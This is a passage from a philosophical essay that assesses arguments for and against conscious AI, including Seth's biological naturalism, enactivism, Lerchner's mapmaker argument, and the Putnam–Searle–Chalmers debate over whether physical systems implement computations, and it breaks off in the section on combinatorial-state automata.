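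Seth's biological naturalism is the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He bases it on predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its predictions when they are wrong. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, mainly to control them. For example, it might predict a certain blood pressure and then act to bring the pressure to that level. Seth suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they involve these predictions about the body. He also thinks that regulation continues down to single cells. One study found that some of a neuron's firing may protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, the firing that carries signals can't be separated from the cell's upkeep.

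To connect prediction with staying alive, Seth uses the free energy principle. Let *s* be a sensory signal and p(*s*) its probability according to the organism's model of the world. The surprise of the signal is −ln p(*s*), which is large when the signal was unlikely. Variational free energy, F, is

F = −ln p(*s*) + D

where D measures how far the organism's current guess about the cause of the signal is from the best guess its model allows. Since D is never negative, F is never less than the surprise. An organism can lower F by improving its guess, or by acting so that it receives signals it expects. On this theory, living things persist by staying in the states they expect to be in.

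Seth also suggests that minimising this quantity in perception and minimising thermodynamic free energy in metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing. This is the most doubtful step in his argument, and he acknowledges that people dispute it. Nothing in the equation refers to metabolism, and engineers routinely write software that minimises F. Seth accepts that predictive processing can run as an algorithm, but considers such algorithms a poor substitute for what happens in a living brain.

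Seth makes claims of varying strength. The most cautious is that we can understand human experience only in the light of our nature as living organisms, which could be true even if machines were conscious too. He leans towards a stronger view, that consciousness depends on living material itself, but says he may be wrong altogether. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) distinguishes arguments that digital consciousness is improbable from arguments that it is strictly impossible, and Seth's argument is of the first kind. Because he also allows for life that isn't based on carbon, *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places his position between functionalism and biological naturalism.

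*On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* objects that Seth makes the possibility of conscious AI depend too heavily on computational functionalism, when other views also allow it, including non-computational versions of functionalism. Other views do allow it, but the objection partly reflects Seth's use of "AI", which normally means digital computation on standard hardware. He says explicitly that other kinds of artefact might be conscious.

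Seth has much in common with enactivists, but many of them reject his view that the brain infers the causes of its signals. They also apply sense-making to all living things, whereas he does not claim that a bacterium has a point of view. He also thinks a cerebral organoid, a small piece of brain tissue grown in a dish, could conceivably be conscious without a body or surroundings to deal with. Such consciousness would be hard to reconcile with the idea that experience is a way of relating to one's surroundings.

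Block's *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025) develops his suggestion that chemical signalling between neurons might matter to experience. In his terms, consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer (the thing that plays a given role) as well as the right computation. According to *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he notes that chemical signalling makes inhibition possible, but admits that some purely electrical synapses also inhibit.

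In a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that the mechanism matters, not the material. Neurons that used other ions in place of calcium and potassium might do just as well if they worked in a similar way. He doesn't claim strong evidence for a biological requirement, which he considers about as plausible as computational functionalism.

Block's proposal doesn't require anything to be at stake for the system. Artificial neurons that a laboratory supplied and repaired could have the right mechanisms without doing anything to maintain themselves. An abstract for a keynote at ESPP (2026), a conference on philosophy and psychology, rejects his starting point and comes closer to enactivism. It argues that the role and the realizer can't be separated in living, conscious beings, so it makes little sense to ask which produces consciousness.

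### Why should staying alive feel like anything?

Even if everything enactivists say about the bacterium is true, the bacterium may not feel hungry, and Thompson doesn't claim that it does. In *Mind in Life* he thought it unlikely that such a simple organism is aware of itself, and suggested that this kind of awareness probably requires a nervous system. So sense-making, as he describes it, can take place without subjective presence.

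The human body provides evidence for the same conclusion. Under general anaesthesia, a patient's cells go on making proteins and repairing their membranes while she feels nothing. An enactivist could reply that experience depends on how the organism as a whole regulates itself, and anaesthetics do disrupt some of this, including the control of body temperature. But in dreamless sleep people still breathe, keep warm and shift position after lying on one arm for too long. If these activities are sense-making, they don't seem to be enough for experience.

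The philosopher Hans Jonas, who strongly influenced enactivism, thought that an organism's need to stay alive already gives it a kind of inwardness. Thompson uses this idea to narrow the gap between mind and matter. On his account, we should ask how a living body, which already has concerns, comes to feel them, rather than how experience gets added to a mere physical mechanism. That may be a better question, but answering it still requires explaining how something comes to be felt.

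Nick Lane's more specific proposal, as Seth describes it, is that feeling has its physical basis in the electrical potential that metabolism maintains across a bacterium's membrane. This potential combines a lot of information about the cell's condition and its circumstances. The needle on a pressure gauge also combines a lot of information, so Lane needs to explain why the potential is felt and the needle's position isn't.

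Self-maintenance explains what experiences are like better than it explains why there are any. In the simple functionalist theory of pain, a person in pain wants to be out of that state, but the theory doesn't explain why. An enactivist can say that burning destroys tissue the person needs, and that pain is a way of being affected by that threat. Functionalists could also use this explanation, since evolution would favour animals that try to avoid being burned. But they and enactivists would still disagree about whether the threat has to be to something alive.

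### Could a machine be precarious?

Engineers can easily build a robot that looks for a charger when its battery is low. They can also give it internal variables to keep within bounds, as Di Paolo himself did in a simulation published in 2000. He evolved robots that approached lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. If a neuron's activity left this range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors. The robots turned away from the lights at first, but some eventually approached them again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors while evolving.

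This adaptation goes well beyond the clockwork arm's. But Di Paolo had chosen the range himself, and a robot that strayed outside it didn't begin to fall apart. Seth thinks physical robots could do better, because they have real needs for energy and intact parts and so could have real forms of self-regulation. But he says they would not be autopoietic, since they would not continually produce their own components.

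The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed a related idea, mortal computation. An ordinary program survives when one machine breaks, but a mortal program would depend so closely on the quirks of one piece of hardware that it would be lost with it. Seth thinks that if brains compute at all, they probably compute this way. Mortal computation is still not precarious in the enactive sense, because a mortal program need not do anything to keep its hardware working.

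Enactivists have to look for the difference between a living cell and a computer in what each does while active, because both can pause. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for years with almost no metabolism and then start growing again, and a computer can be switched off for years and switched on again. An active cell continually replaces its own parts, whereas a computer's parts come from a factory and stay much the same.

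A machine could in principle have this feature too. It would need parts that wear out and an organisation that replaces them, and it would have to obtain the materials by its own activity. The enactive definitions don't require it to be made of carbon compounds or to have evolved. Seth says that synthetic biology has come closest, although biologists have so far modified existing cells rather than made living cells from scratch. Such a machine would be an artificial organism, and if it were conscious, that would not show that running a program is enough for consciousness.

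*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* describes one form of biological naturalism on which computers lack something, perhaps a metabolism, that they would need for some broad kind of functional sophistication. Researchers could test this by naming the ability and seeing whether a computer can acquire it. If metabolism instead matters to experience without affecting what a system can do, no such test is available, and enactivists have the same difficulty as supporters of integrated information theory.

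### Is enactivism a kind of functionalism?

Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the cognitivist triad*, argues that autopoietic enactivism is a radical form of functionalism with a biological basis, although people usually regard enactivism and functionalism as rivals. He considers multiple realisation an important consequence of functionalism but not a requirement.

The enactive definitions read like functionalist ones. Autopoiesis and autonomy are patterns of dependence among processes, and adaptivity is a way of responding to states that threaten the system. Maturana and Varela called living things "autopoietic machines" and distinguished the organisation that makes something a living system from the components that realise it.

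Gonçalves also argues that enactivism is compatible with computationalism. Enactivists have often rejected computation because they associate it with symbols that represent the world. Gonçalves relies instead on Piccinini's mechanistic account, on which a physical system can compute without its states having any meaning. He adds that describing something as a computer always involves a perspective, but the system's causal structure limits which descriptions are acceptable. A biologist could therefore say that the bacterium's receptors compute a difference between past and present sugar levels without saying that they represent sugar.

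An enactivist could accept most of this and still reject computational functionalism. A metabolism's role is to make the actual material of a cell. Seth describes a kind of functionalism that allows for this by including materials in the definition of a function, so that a process counts as digestion only if it breaks down real food. On that view, a computer running the right program would still lack an organism's functional organisation.

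The enactivist can also point out that even if a system computes, computing may not be how it makes sense of the world. A bacterium and a pocket calculator might both compute differences, but only the bacterium has to feed itself to survive. Gonçalves's conclusion is therefore weaker than many computationalists would like. He reconciles enactivism with modified versions of functionalism and computationalism. Because his subject is cognition, the reconciliation would not by itself explain why any cognition comes with experience.

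A less convincing answer would be that functional roles exist only from an observer's point of view, while an organism's needs exist for the organism. If a cell's membrane depends on its reactions, that dependence is part of the cell's causal organisation, which a functionalist describes rather than invents. To show that the description leaves something out, enactivists would have to show that there is something it is like to have the need, and the bacterium example doesn't show this.

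### Can organisms do what Turing machines can't?

Computationalism would face a different problem if living things did something that no computer could do. A function is computable if some finite procedure gives the right output for every input. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any such procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "procedure" is an informal notion, but every general model of computation proposed so far has turned out to compute the same functions.

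There are functions that none of these models can compute. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program, whether it would eventually stop when given its own text as input. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on whatever text it receives. If H outputs "stops", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

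Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, suggest that life and cognition may not be entirely computable, and that researchers should take non-algorithmic possibilities seriously. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown any physical process to be undecidable. The existing proofs of undecidability concern mathematical models that contain some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and nature may contain no such infinity.

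Watching behaviour also can't settle whether organisms exceed Turing machines. Any finite record of a bacterium's responses to its surroundings would fit in a lookup table, which a Turing machine can follow. Evidence that organisms exceed Turing machines would have to come indirectly, from a well-supported physical theory that implied it.

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands also distinguish what can be modeled computationally from what is a computer. The Watt governor uses spinning weights to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed. An engineer can calculate what it will do, but the governor doesn't do the calculation. They take the same view of physical systems in general, so even a perfect computer model of a bacterium would not show that the bacterium computes. Computational functionalists would have to argue separately that brains compute.

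Randomness is the easiest way for an organism to go beyond a Turing machine. If a bacterium's tumbles depend on truly random molecular events, no Turing machine could be relied on to produce the same endless series of tumbles. Block made a similar point to Carroll about atomic decay, and noted that people usually respond by refining the definition of computation to exclude such cases. A computer could still match the statistics of the tumbling, or take its random numbers from a Geiger counter, but nobody would expect the Geiger counter to make it conscious.

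## The argument that sense-making must come before computation

Enactivists find sense-making in a living body's interactions with its surroundings. Other philosophers argue that computational descriptions are made by people, who can make them only because the world already means something to them. They conclude that computation can't be the source of meaning or experience. "Sense-making" is broader here than in enactive theory, and covers any activity by which something comes to mean something to a subject.

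The argument grew out of a more modest one about science in general.

### Husserl's complaint about Galileo

Edmund Husserl founded phenomenology, the systematic study of experience as people live through it. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, written in the 1930s, he traced geometry back to practical skills such as surveying land. Craftsmen learned to make edges straighter and surfaces flatter, and geometers imagined the end of that process, a perfectly straight line that nobody has ever seen. Galileo then treated nature as if it consisted of such shapes. Warmth and colour have no shape, so physicists measured them indirectly, through something else that varies with them.

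Husserl accepted the scientific method of idealisation but objected that people had come to mistake its results for the world itself, an error he called surreptitious substitution. They had forgotten the world of ordinary perception, from which scientists draw their idealisations and to which they return whenever they read a dial.

*The Blind Spot* (2024), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the enactivist Evan Thompson, gives a recent version of this complaint. One of its examples is temperature, which people first knew by feeling hot and cold. They noticed that some liquids expand when things feel hotter, built thermometers, and found these more consistent than touch. Physicists later defined temperature as an abstract quantity that makes no reference to sensation. It is a mistake to conclude from this that only molecular motion is real and felt warmth is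 mere appearance, because without felt warmth nobody would have known what the first thermometers were for. The "blind spot" is this forgotten role of experience as the source of science.

None of this shows that Putnam was wrong to say that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. The history explains how people came to have the concept of temperature, not what temperature consists of. The sun was hot before there was anyone to feel it, and Frank, Gleiser and Thompson don't think that minds made the sun. They describe a loop in which the universe produced living bodies that have experiences, and these beings know everything they know about the universe through experience.

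The French philosopher of science Michel Bitbol similarly argues that experience is primary, notably in the 2008 paper *Is Consciousness Primary?* A neuroscientist who wants to prove that experience derives from the brain might look at a scan on a screen and listen to a volunteer's report, which she understands because she has experiences herself. Her proof relies on experience at every stage, so it can't show that experience is secondary. Bitbol claims that experience comes first in method and in each person's own existence. He doesn't infer that the universe consists of experience, and he declines to offer a rival theory of what everything is made of.

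Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026), in *We need to explain subjective experience*, name the two claims that Bitbol distinguishes. Experience has epistemological primacy if people know it directly but have to infer physical things. It has ontological primacy if it is what fundamentally exists. On their reading, integrated information theory's proponents accept both claims. A neuron, for example, would then exist only if it were conscious, it belonged to a conscious whole, or a conscious being were observing or manipulating it. Someone can accept the epistemological claim and still find this ontological claim hard to believe.

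### Symbols and the people who use them

A narrower version of the argument concerns symbols. Horst's *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996) criticised the theory that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in the head, and that thoughts are about things because the symbols are about those things. This theory is associated mainly with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Horst asked what people mean when they call something a symbol, and he credits Husserl with a lasting influence on this approach.

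Horst separates three things that "symbol" might mean. A mark is a marker when it counts as a particular letter, as the shape P counts as one letter for an English reader and another for a Greek one. A string of letters is a signifier when it stands for something, as p-a-i-n stands for a sensation in English and for bread in French. A mark is a counter when it has a place in a system of rules, like a piece in a board game. In each case, the mark's status depends on the conventions or intentions of the people who use it.

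The theory about thought is circular, because it explains what thoughts mean by what inner symbols mean, and symbols have meaning because of what people think and intend. There are also no agreed conventions for reading brain states.

Computationalists can answer that by "symbol" they mean a brain state with a certain causal role, which doesn't depend on conventions. Horst responds that they then can't rely on what we know about ordinary symbols, and have to explain from the beginning how such a state can be about something.

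This is a good objection to the claim that symbols explain meaning. It is much weaker against computational functionalism about consciousness, which doesn't require inner states to mean anything. Horst claims less than some critics of computationalism. He doesn't think that research in cognitive science depends on Fodor's theory, and in a preface to the 2011 edition he wrote that he now had less trust in philosophers' intuitions about what is possible or necessary.

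Horst also points out an ambiguity in the idea that symbols derive their meaning from minds. It could be a causal claim, for example that a sundial's marks mean hours because somebody carved them for that purpose. Or it could be a conceptual claim, that to call a mark a symbol for noon *is* to say something about people who carve or read such marks. If only the causal claim is true, a mark could remain a symbol after everybody had gone. The argument that computation presupposes a mind needs something closer to the conceptual claim.

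A related, informal argument appeared in August 2012 on the Everything List, an online discussion group. Bruno Marchal held that abstract relations between numbers can give rise to consciousness. Craig Weinberg replied that numbers are themselves experiences, because they "must be inferred by computational agents and cannot exist independently of them". He wanted a theory that begins with irreducible quality. He thought a system could easily work through a set of logical conditions without being aware of anything.

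Weinberg's reason is insufficient. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but Neptune existed independently of that inference. Numbers may be different from planets, but Weinberg would need a further argument to show this. In his answer, Marchal gave DNA as an example of digital encoding and decoding that already occurs at the level of molecules.

### Lerchner's order

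Lerchner, who works at Google DeepMind but writes that his views aren't necessarily the company's, has turned these ideas into an argument against computational functionalism. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Computation needs a finite alphabet, a set of symbols fixed in advance, such as {0, 1}.
2. Physical processes can settle into stable states, but they don't supply an alphabet.
3. Assigning physical states to an alphabet takes an agent with concepts.
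4. Agents get their concepts from experience.
5. So the order is physics → consciousness → concepts → computation.
6. Functionalists have the order physics → computation → consciousness. They are trying to produce the mapmaker out of something that only a mapmaker could have made.

The second step rests on a distinction between discretisation and alphabetisation. Discretisation is a physical process, such as a transistor settling at five volts, that helps to suppress noise. Alphabetisation is treating a range of different physical states as the same symbol. In Lerchner's example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but it does not change the computation because the mapmaker assigns both voltages to the same symbol. He concludes that the causal dynamics of a computation depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules.

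In the fourth step, he describes how someone acquires the concept of red. She meets many red things, filters out what varies, and keeps what the experiences have in common. She can then link this concept to a voltage, but the link is arbitrary, and the experience cannot be recovered from the voltage.

Lerchner connects this argument with Husserl and *The Blind Spot*. On this view, scientists invent the alphabet of symbols, project it onto the machine, and then claim to have found it there.

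On Lerchner's view, experience depends on certain physical dynamics, which a non-biological system could in principle have. Such a system would be conscious because of its physical constitution, not because of any program it ran.

In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) defend the argument and trace its ancestry, beginning with Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory. They also compare Lerchner with Luciano Floridi, who holds that scientists can describe a system at several levels of abstraction, each of which picks out some features and ignores others. Floridi's point is about method, and he stays largely neutral about what the system really is. Lerchner, however, needs a claim about what the system really is, and the question is whether he has an argument for it.

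### Does the process need the describer?

Every description needs a describer, but Lerchner's conclusion follows from this only if computation is itself a description, or at least exists only under one.

Some things depend on a describer, such as a coin's being heads or a position's being checkmate. If nobody had ever played chess, no arrangement of wooden pieces would be checkmate. To describe digestion, a biologist needs concepts and has to make choices that the facts don't settle, such as whether gut bacteria belong to the digestive system. But animals digested food for hundreds of millions of years before there were biologists. If a process depended on a describer just because describing it requires one, digestion would depend on biologists, and so would the metabolism that Lerchner's own account of experience relies on.

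Lerchner has to show that computation depends on human convention in the way that checkmate does and digestion doesn't. His example of the voltages doesn't show this. If the next gate in the circuit responds in the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts, it will keep doing so even if an engineer decides that the two voltages are different symbols.

Ma and Kanai argue that an observer can call a circuit's high voltage "0" and its low voltage "1" without error, but if she puts the boundary between them in the wrong place, she will make false predictions about what the circuit does when she changes its inputs. They compare the levels at which one can describe a computing system to the different descriptions of a heart, which is a pump, a gland and an electrical oscillator. An observer chooses among these descriptions but does not create what they describe.

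Lerchner anticipates a reply like this and answers that the mapmaker is still there but hidden. Picking out any physical state as a "readout" already sorts it into an alphabet, and the same sequence of voltages could equally well be read as a melody or a list of share prices. This example shows that a sequence of voltages has no single meaning, but it doesn't rule out a fact about which voltages make the next gate switch, and the functionalist's claim is about facts of this kind.

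In a related argument, Bishop and Nasuto accept that philosophers such as Piccinini have improved computationalism by tying computation to real mechanisms. But they argue that someone still has to choose a system's boundaries and decide which physical differences count as differences of state, and that the physical facts alone don't settle these choices. They are right that someone has to choose, but someone also has to make these choices when describing the gut.

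They also borrow the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals and symbols. A signal is a physical thing that produces a certain response, like five volts in a circuit, while a symbol has a meaning and belongs to the human world. In these terms, computers handle only signals. Functionalists can agree, because neurons handle only signals too, and their theory was always about how a system's parts affect one another.

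The argument's first step has a separate problem. Lerchner says that processing information in the strict sense requires a finite alphabet, and attributes this requirement to Claude Shannon's theory of information, but Shannon's 1948 paper also covers signals that vary continuously. Lerchner maintains that analogue computers need a mapmaker too. His example is a clock, which he says is only moving metal until someone reads its hands as showing three o'clock. But a clock is made to be read, so a better comparison is something whose states affect its own next states, such as the Watt governor, which regulates its engine whether or not anyone is watching.

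The charge that computationalists confuse map and territory does not require a premise about experience. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff makes it without one in *The Idealized Mind* (2025). In *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, he accuses Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, of confusing a computational model with the system it models, which she denies. In *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, Kirchhoff accepts the use of computational models to study the brain and doubts only that nervous systems literally compute.

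Mazviita Chirimuuta has similar doubts about neuroscience. According to a review of her book *The Brain Abstracted*, she argues that researchers study simplified preparations, cut off from an animal's body and history, and that they partly construct the systems their theories apply to. The patterns they find are reproducible, but she doesn't think these patterns belong to nature independently of the researchers' work.

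If Kirchhoff is right, computational functionalists lack good evidence that brains carry out the computations they have in mind, which would be a serious problem for them. But the problem would arise because the models are simpler than real brains, and it would not support the idea that consciousness has to come before computation.

### An alphabet in every cell

The genetic code is a good test of the second and third steps, because it looks like an alphabet that no one assigned.

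To make a protein, a cell copies a stretch of DNA into RNA and reads the RNA three bases at a time. There are four kinds of base, so there are 4³ = 64 possible triplets. In the standard code, 61 of them each specify one of twenty amino acids, and the other three mark the end of the protein. Several triplets can specify the same amino acid, as GGU, GGC, GGA and GGG all do for glycine.

The genetic code has most of what Lerchner says a mapmaker must provide. Its set of triplets is finite. No two copies of GGC are ever in exactly the same physical state, because their atoms are constantly moving, but the cell's machinery treats them as interchangeable. The assignment of amino acids to triplets even seems partly arbitrary. Specific enzymes attach the amino acids to adaptor molecules, which link them to triplets, and with different adaptors the same triplet would specify something else. In human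 cells, for example, UGA normally ends a protein, but in the mitochondria, which have their own DNA, it specifies the amino acid tryptophan.

Lerchner's paper doesn't discuss the example, but it suggests two possible replies. The first is that "code" is a biologist's metaphor and the cell contains only chemistry. Functionalists could then say the same about computers. If ordinary chemistry can sort varied physical states into a few kinds and respond to each kind in a regular way, so can electronics. And if this shouldn't be called "computation", they can restate their theory without the word.

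The other reply is that the cell itself is the mapmaker. Lerchner says something similar in response to the worry that his theory puts a little decoder inside the head. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, and that its metabolism directly filters its surroundings into discrete states, so it doesn't choose how to divide them up.

That answer deals with the little decoder but raises a problem about bacteria, which have a metabolism and a genetic code. If a bacterium counts as a mapmaker, the third and fourth steps imply that it has concepts and experiences, and even Thompson doubted that such a simple organism is aware of itself. If it doesn't, then a metabolism can sort physical states into a finite set without concepts, and the third step is false.

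Cells and computers do differ in that engineers designed the computer's alphabet, while natural selection shaped the cell's. But this is Horst's causal claim again, a fact about where the alphabet came from. It also doesn't help with brains, the functionalist's main example. Nobody designed a neuron to fire in an all-or-nothing way, or the next neuron to respond when it does, so if neurons have an alphabet, it is like the cell's.

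### Do concepts need experience?

Responding to Lerchner's paper, Alex Bogdan objects that it assumes having a real concept requires consciousness, and so risks settling the issue by definition.

Lerchner does defend the fourth step against a possible objection, that computer programs form concepts without any experience when they sort unlabelled data into clusters. He answers that such a program finds only a dense region in a mathematical space, and that for the cluster to be a concept of redness, its members must share an experience of red.

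This may well be true of a sighted person's concept of red. But the argument works only if the third step needs the same kind of concept, and it doesn't seem to. An engineer who has been blind from birth could build a camera that sorts red light from green. She would be the mapmaker for its two symbols without ever having had the experience that one of them stands for. Lerchner could reply that her understanding of light ultimately comes from her other experiences. No doubt it does, but that shows only that the people who design computers are conscious, which functionalists never denied.

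The word "concept" therefore has two meanings in the argument. If a concept is whatever lets a system sort things reliably, assigning states to an alphabet may require concepts, but nothing yet shows that concepts require experience. If a concept must contain experience, the fourth step, that concepts require experience, is true by definition. But then the third step, that assigning states to an alphabet requires concepts, is false for the genetic code and probably for the gate that responds the same way to 2.0 and 2.1 volts.

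Functionalists can also agree that people have concepts only because they have experiences. They can add that the mapmaker's brain does the experiencing and abstracting, and that another system with the right organisation could do the same. Their account is circular only if her brain could not have that organisation until somebody described it.

### The robot with a camera

Critics often suggest that computers lack understanding because they have no contact with the world, and that a robot with cameras and arms would be different. Searle, who called this the robot reply, answered in 1980 that the man in the Chinese room would still only be shuffling characters, even if some came from a camera and others moved a motor.

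Lerchner reaches the same conclusion and calls the opposing view the transduction fallacy. The robot's sensors turn heat or light into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, a program computes new numbers, and motors turn these into movement. The program operates only on numbers. This is still true when the program is a neural network with no symbols that a human could read, as in many modern robots, because the hardware stores each value as a number from a finite set. Lerchner grants that sensors can connect a robot's internal states with the right things in the world, but he denies that this connection gives the robot any experience.

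He is right that a camera doesn't obviously add experience. But he then argues that if running the program did give the robot experience, the chip's material alone would have to make it capable of consciousness, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because changing the program changes how the chip's states cause one another, even though the silicon stays the same, and functionalists think such differences matter. Whether they amount to the organisation of a mind is a further question.

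The argument also can't rule out a conscious robot. Even if experience never comes from symbols as such, a working computer is still a physical object with many processes occurring inside it, and Lerchner allows that some non-biological objects might have the right dynamics. To exclude computers, he would have to say what the right dynamics are, but he presents not needing a complete theory of consciousness as an advantage of his approach. His premises therefore don't support his claim that digital machines are "precluded" from having experiences.

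### A weak claim and a strong one

Writers in this tradition make two claims that are easy to confuse. The weak claim is that no account of experience can start from outside experience, because somebody's experience has already supplied its evidence and concepts. The strong claim is that computation can't constitute experience.

The weak claim is very plausible, and Husserl, Bitbol and *The Blind Spot* give good reasons for it. But it applies to every theory, since someone who explains consciousness by metabolism or by causal power has also learned what she knows by looking and thinking. It therefore gives us no reason to prefer one of these theories over another. It does give us a reason not to say that science has shown experience to be unreal, and perhaps a reason to expect that a purely objective theory will leave experience unexplained.

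Lerchner argues that functionalists have set themselves an impossible task because they try to reconstruct experience from entirely objective terms. But his own sequence also starts from objective terms, since it begins with physics and its first arrow runs from "thermodynamic organizations" to consciousness. A strict follower of Husserl would add that thermodynamics is itself a scientific abstraction, so putting it first is another surreptitious substitution. Lerchner can reasonably answer that he means the physical processes themselves, not anyone's theory of them, but functionalists give the same answer about causal organisation.

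The strong claim doesn't follow from the weak one, even with Lerchner's extra steps. It would follow if computation existed only where someone had assigned meanings to physical states. Ma and Kanai concede that some people use the word this way, and say that such readers may prefer not to call their own view computational functionalism. If the word does mean that, Lerchner is right that computation can't produce a mind. But he set out to refute the view that experience emerges from causal topology, and what he has shown about symbols doesn't refute it.

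## Whether a physical system computes anything without an interpreter

Lerchner's argument would succeed if physical systems computed only when somebody interpreted them. Electronics seems to support this idea, because an engineer can describe the same gate as performing two different logical operations. She can do this by renaming the gate's states or by regrouping them, and regrouping is harder for functionalists to answer.

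### Two gates

One kind of electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a low or a high voltage. Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

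Suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If an engineer reads high as 1 and low as 0, the circuit is an AND gate. If she reads high as 0 and low as 1, it is an OR gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Only the labels differ, so any two voltages that count as the same on one reading also count as the same on the other.

Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate with three voltage ranges: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

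| | Input 2 low | Input 2 middle | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 low | low | middle | middle |
| Input 1 middle | middle | middle | middle |
| Input 1 high | middle | middle | high |

To describe this gate with only two values, the engineer has to group the middle range with one of the others. If she groups it with low and calls both 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate is an AND. If she groups it with high and calls both 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the gate is an OR. This time she has done more than swap names, because 3 volts and 7 volts are different inputs to the AND gate but the same input to the OR gate.

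Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call the renaming "interpretative" indeterminacy and the regrouping "functional" indeterminacy. Swapping 0 and 1 turns AND into OR, so the patterns from Shagrir's two groupings differ only in their names. Another example in the paper separates the two kinds of indeterminacy more clearly. It uses a gate whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. Grouping middle with low gives XOR, and grouping it with high gives OR. Swapping 0 and 1 doesn't turn XOR into OR, so these two patterns differ in more than their names.

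### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam later turned against the functionalism he had introduced. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he tried to prove that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:04. Signals from the rock's surroundings, such as gravity and radiation, keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumes that its total physical state never exactly repeats. Let s₁ stand for all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on. Then define two broader states:

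a = s₁ or s₃

b = s₂ or s₄

| Minute starting | Rock's state | Broader state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | a | A |
| 12:01 | s₂ | b | B |
| 12:02 | s₃ | a | A |
| 12:03 | s₄ | b | B |

Putnam argued that a rock in state a, together with the conditions around it, is determined to go into state b, so the rock seems to implement the automaton. For an automaton that runs A, B, C, A, one would instead group s₁ with s₄, the first and fourth of the rock's successive physical states, and count them as the same state. If running the right automaton were enough for a mind, every rock would have a mind.

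Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to find in a rock, which has no senses or limbs. But Putnam argued that anything with the right relations between inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has those relations. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, since internal states would add nothing to the relations between inputs and outputs.

The broader states look contrived, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could support it.

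Searle similarly said that the wall behind him could count as running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He also claimed separately that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics. Physics attributes properties such as mass and charge to things, but a state is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it as one. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation, requiring the right causes, might exclude the wall, but he didn't think this would help, because the symbols would still depend on an observer.

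### What the rock would have done otherwise

In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers answered Searle with his account of implementation, which requires a reliable physical transition for every rule. In his 1996 paper on rocks, he gives two reasons why Putnam's rock doesn't implement a computation either.

One objection to Putnam's proof is that the rock's transitions aren't reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither a nor b. The proof assumes the rock's actual surroundings during the second minute, so it can't show that state a would have led to state b in other conditions.

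The other is about states that the automaton never enters during the run. Suppose its rules also say that C leads to D and D leads to C. An implementation must have physical states that correspond to C and D, and each must lead to the other whenever it occurs. Putnam's mapping provides no such states. His rock matches only the record of a single run, as the clockwork arm did by chance.

Chalmers then concedes that a slightly more elaborate system would pass. It needs a clock, meaning a part that reliably goes through a sequence of different states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays at whatever setting it has. For the automaton above, map the states as follows:

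| | Odd ticks of the clock | Even ticks of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D |

Even if nobody ever turns the dial to 2, the system would alternate between C and D if somebody did. The same method works for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems probably contain something like a clock, and that marks on a rock could serve as a dial. So Putnam was nearly right about these automata. Chalmers concludes that they are too simple to describe a mind, since each state has only one possible successor.

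Inputs allow a state to have several successors, but they don't solve the problem. If a system keeps a record of all its inputs and has a dial, it implements every single-label automaton with the same relations between inputs and outputs. A device that always outputs zero would then implement an automaton that tests for primes but always outputs zero. Chalmers remarks that two people who behaved alike would also be mentally alike, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

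### Automata with separate parts

Chalmers's solution is the kind of automaton whose internal state is a list, which he calls a combinatorial-state automaton:

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]

The rules determine each part's next value from the current values of all the parts and the inputs. Each part needs its own physical region, and every combination of values, including those that never occur, would have to lead to the right next state.

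The pair of units that copy each other, A and B, shows what this adds. Its rule is

[A, B] → [B, A]

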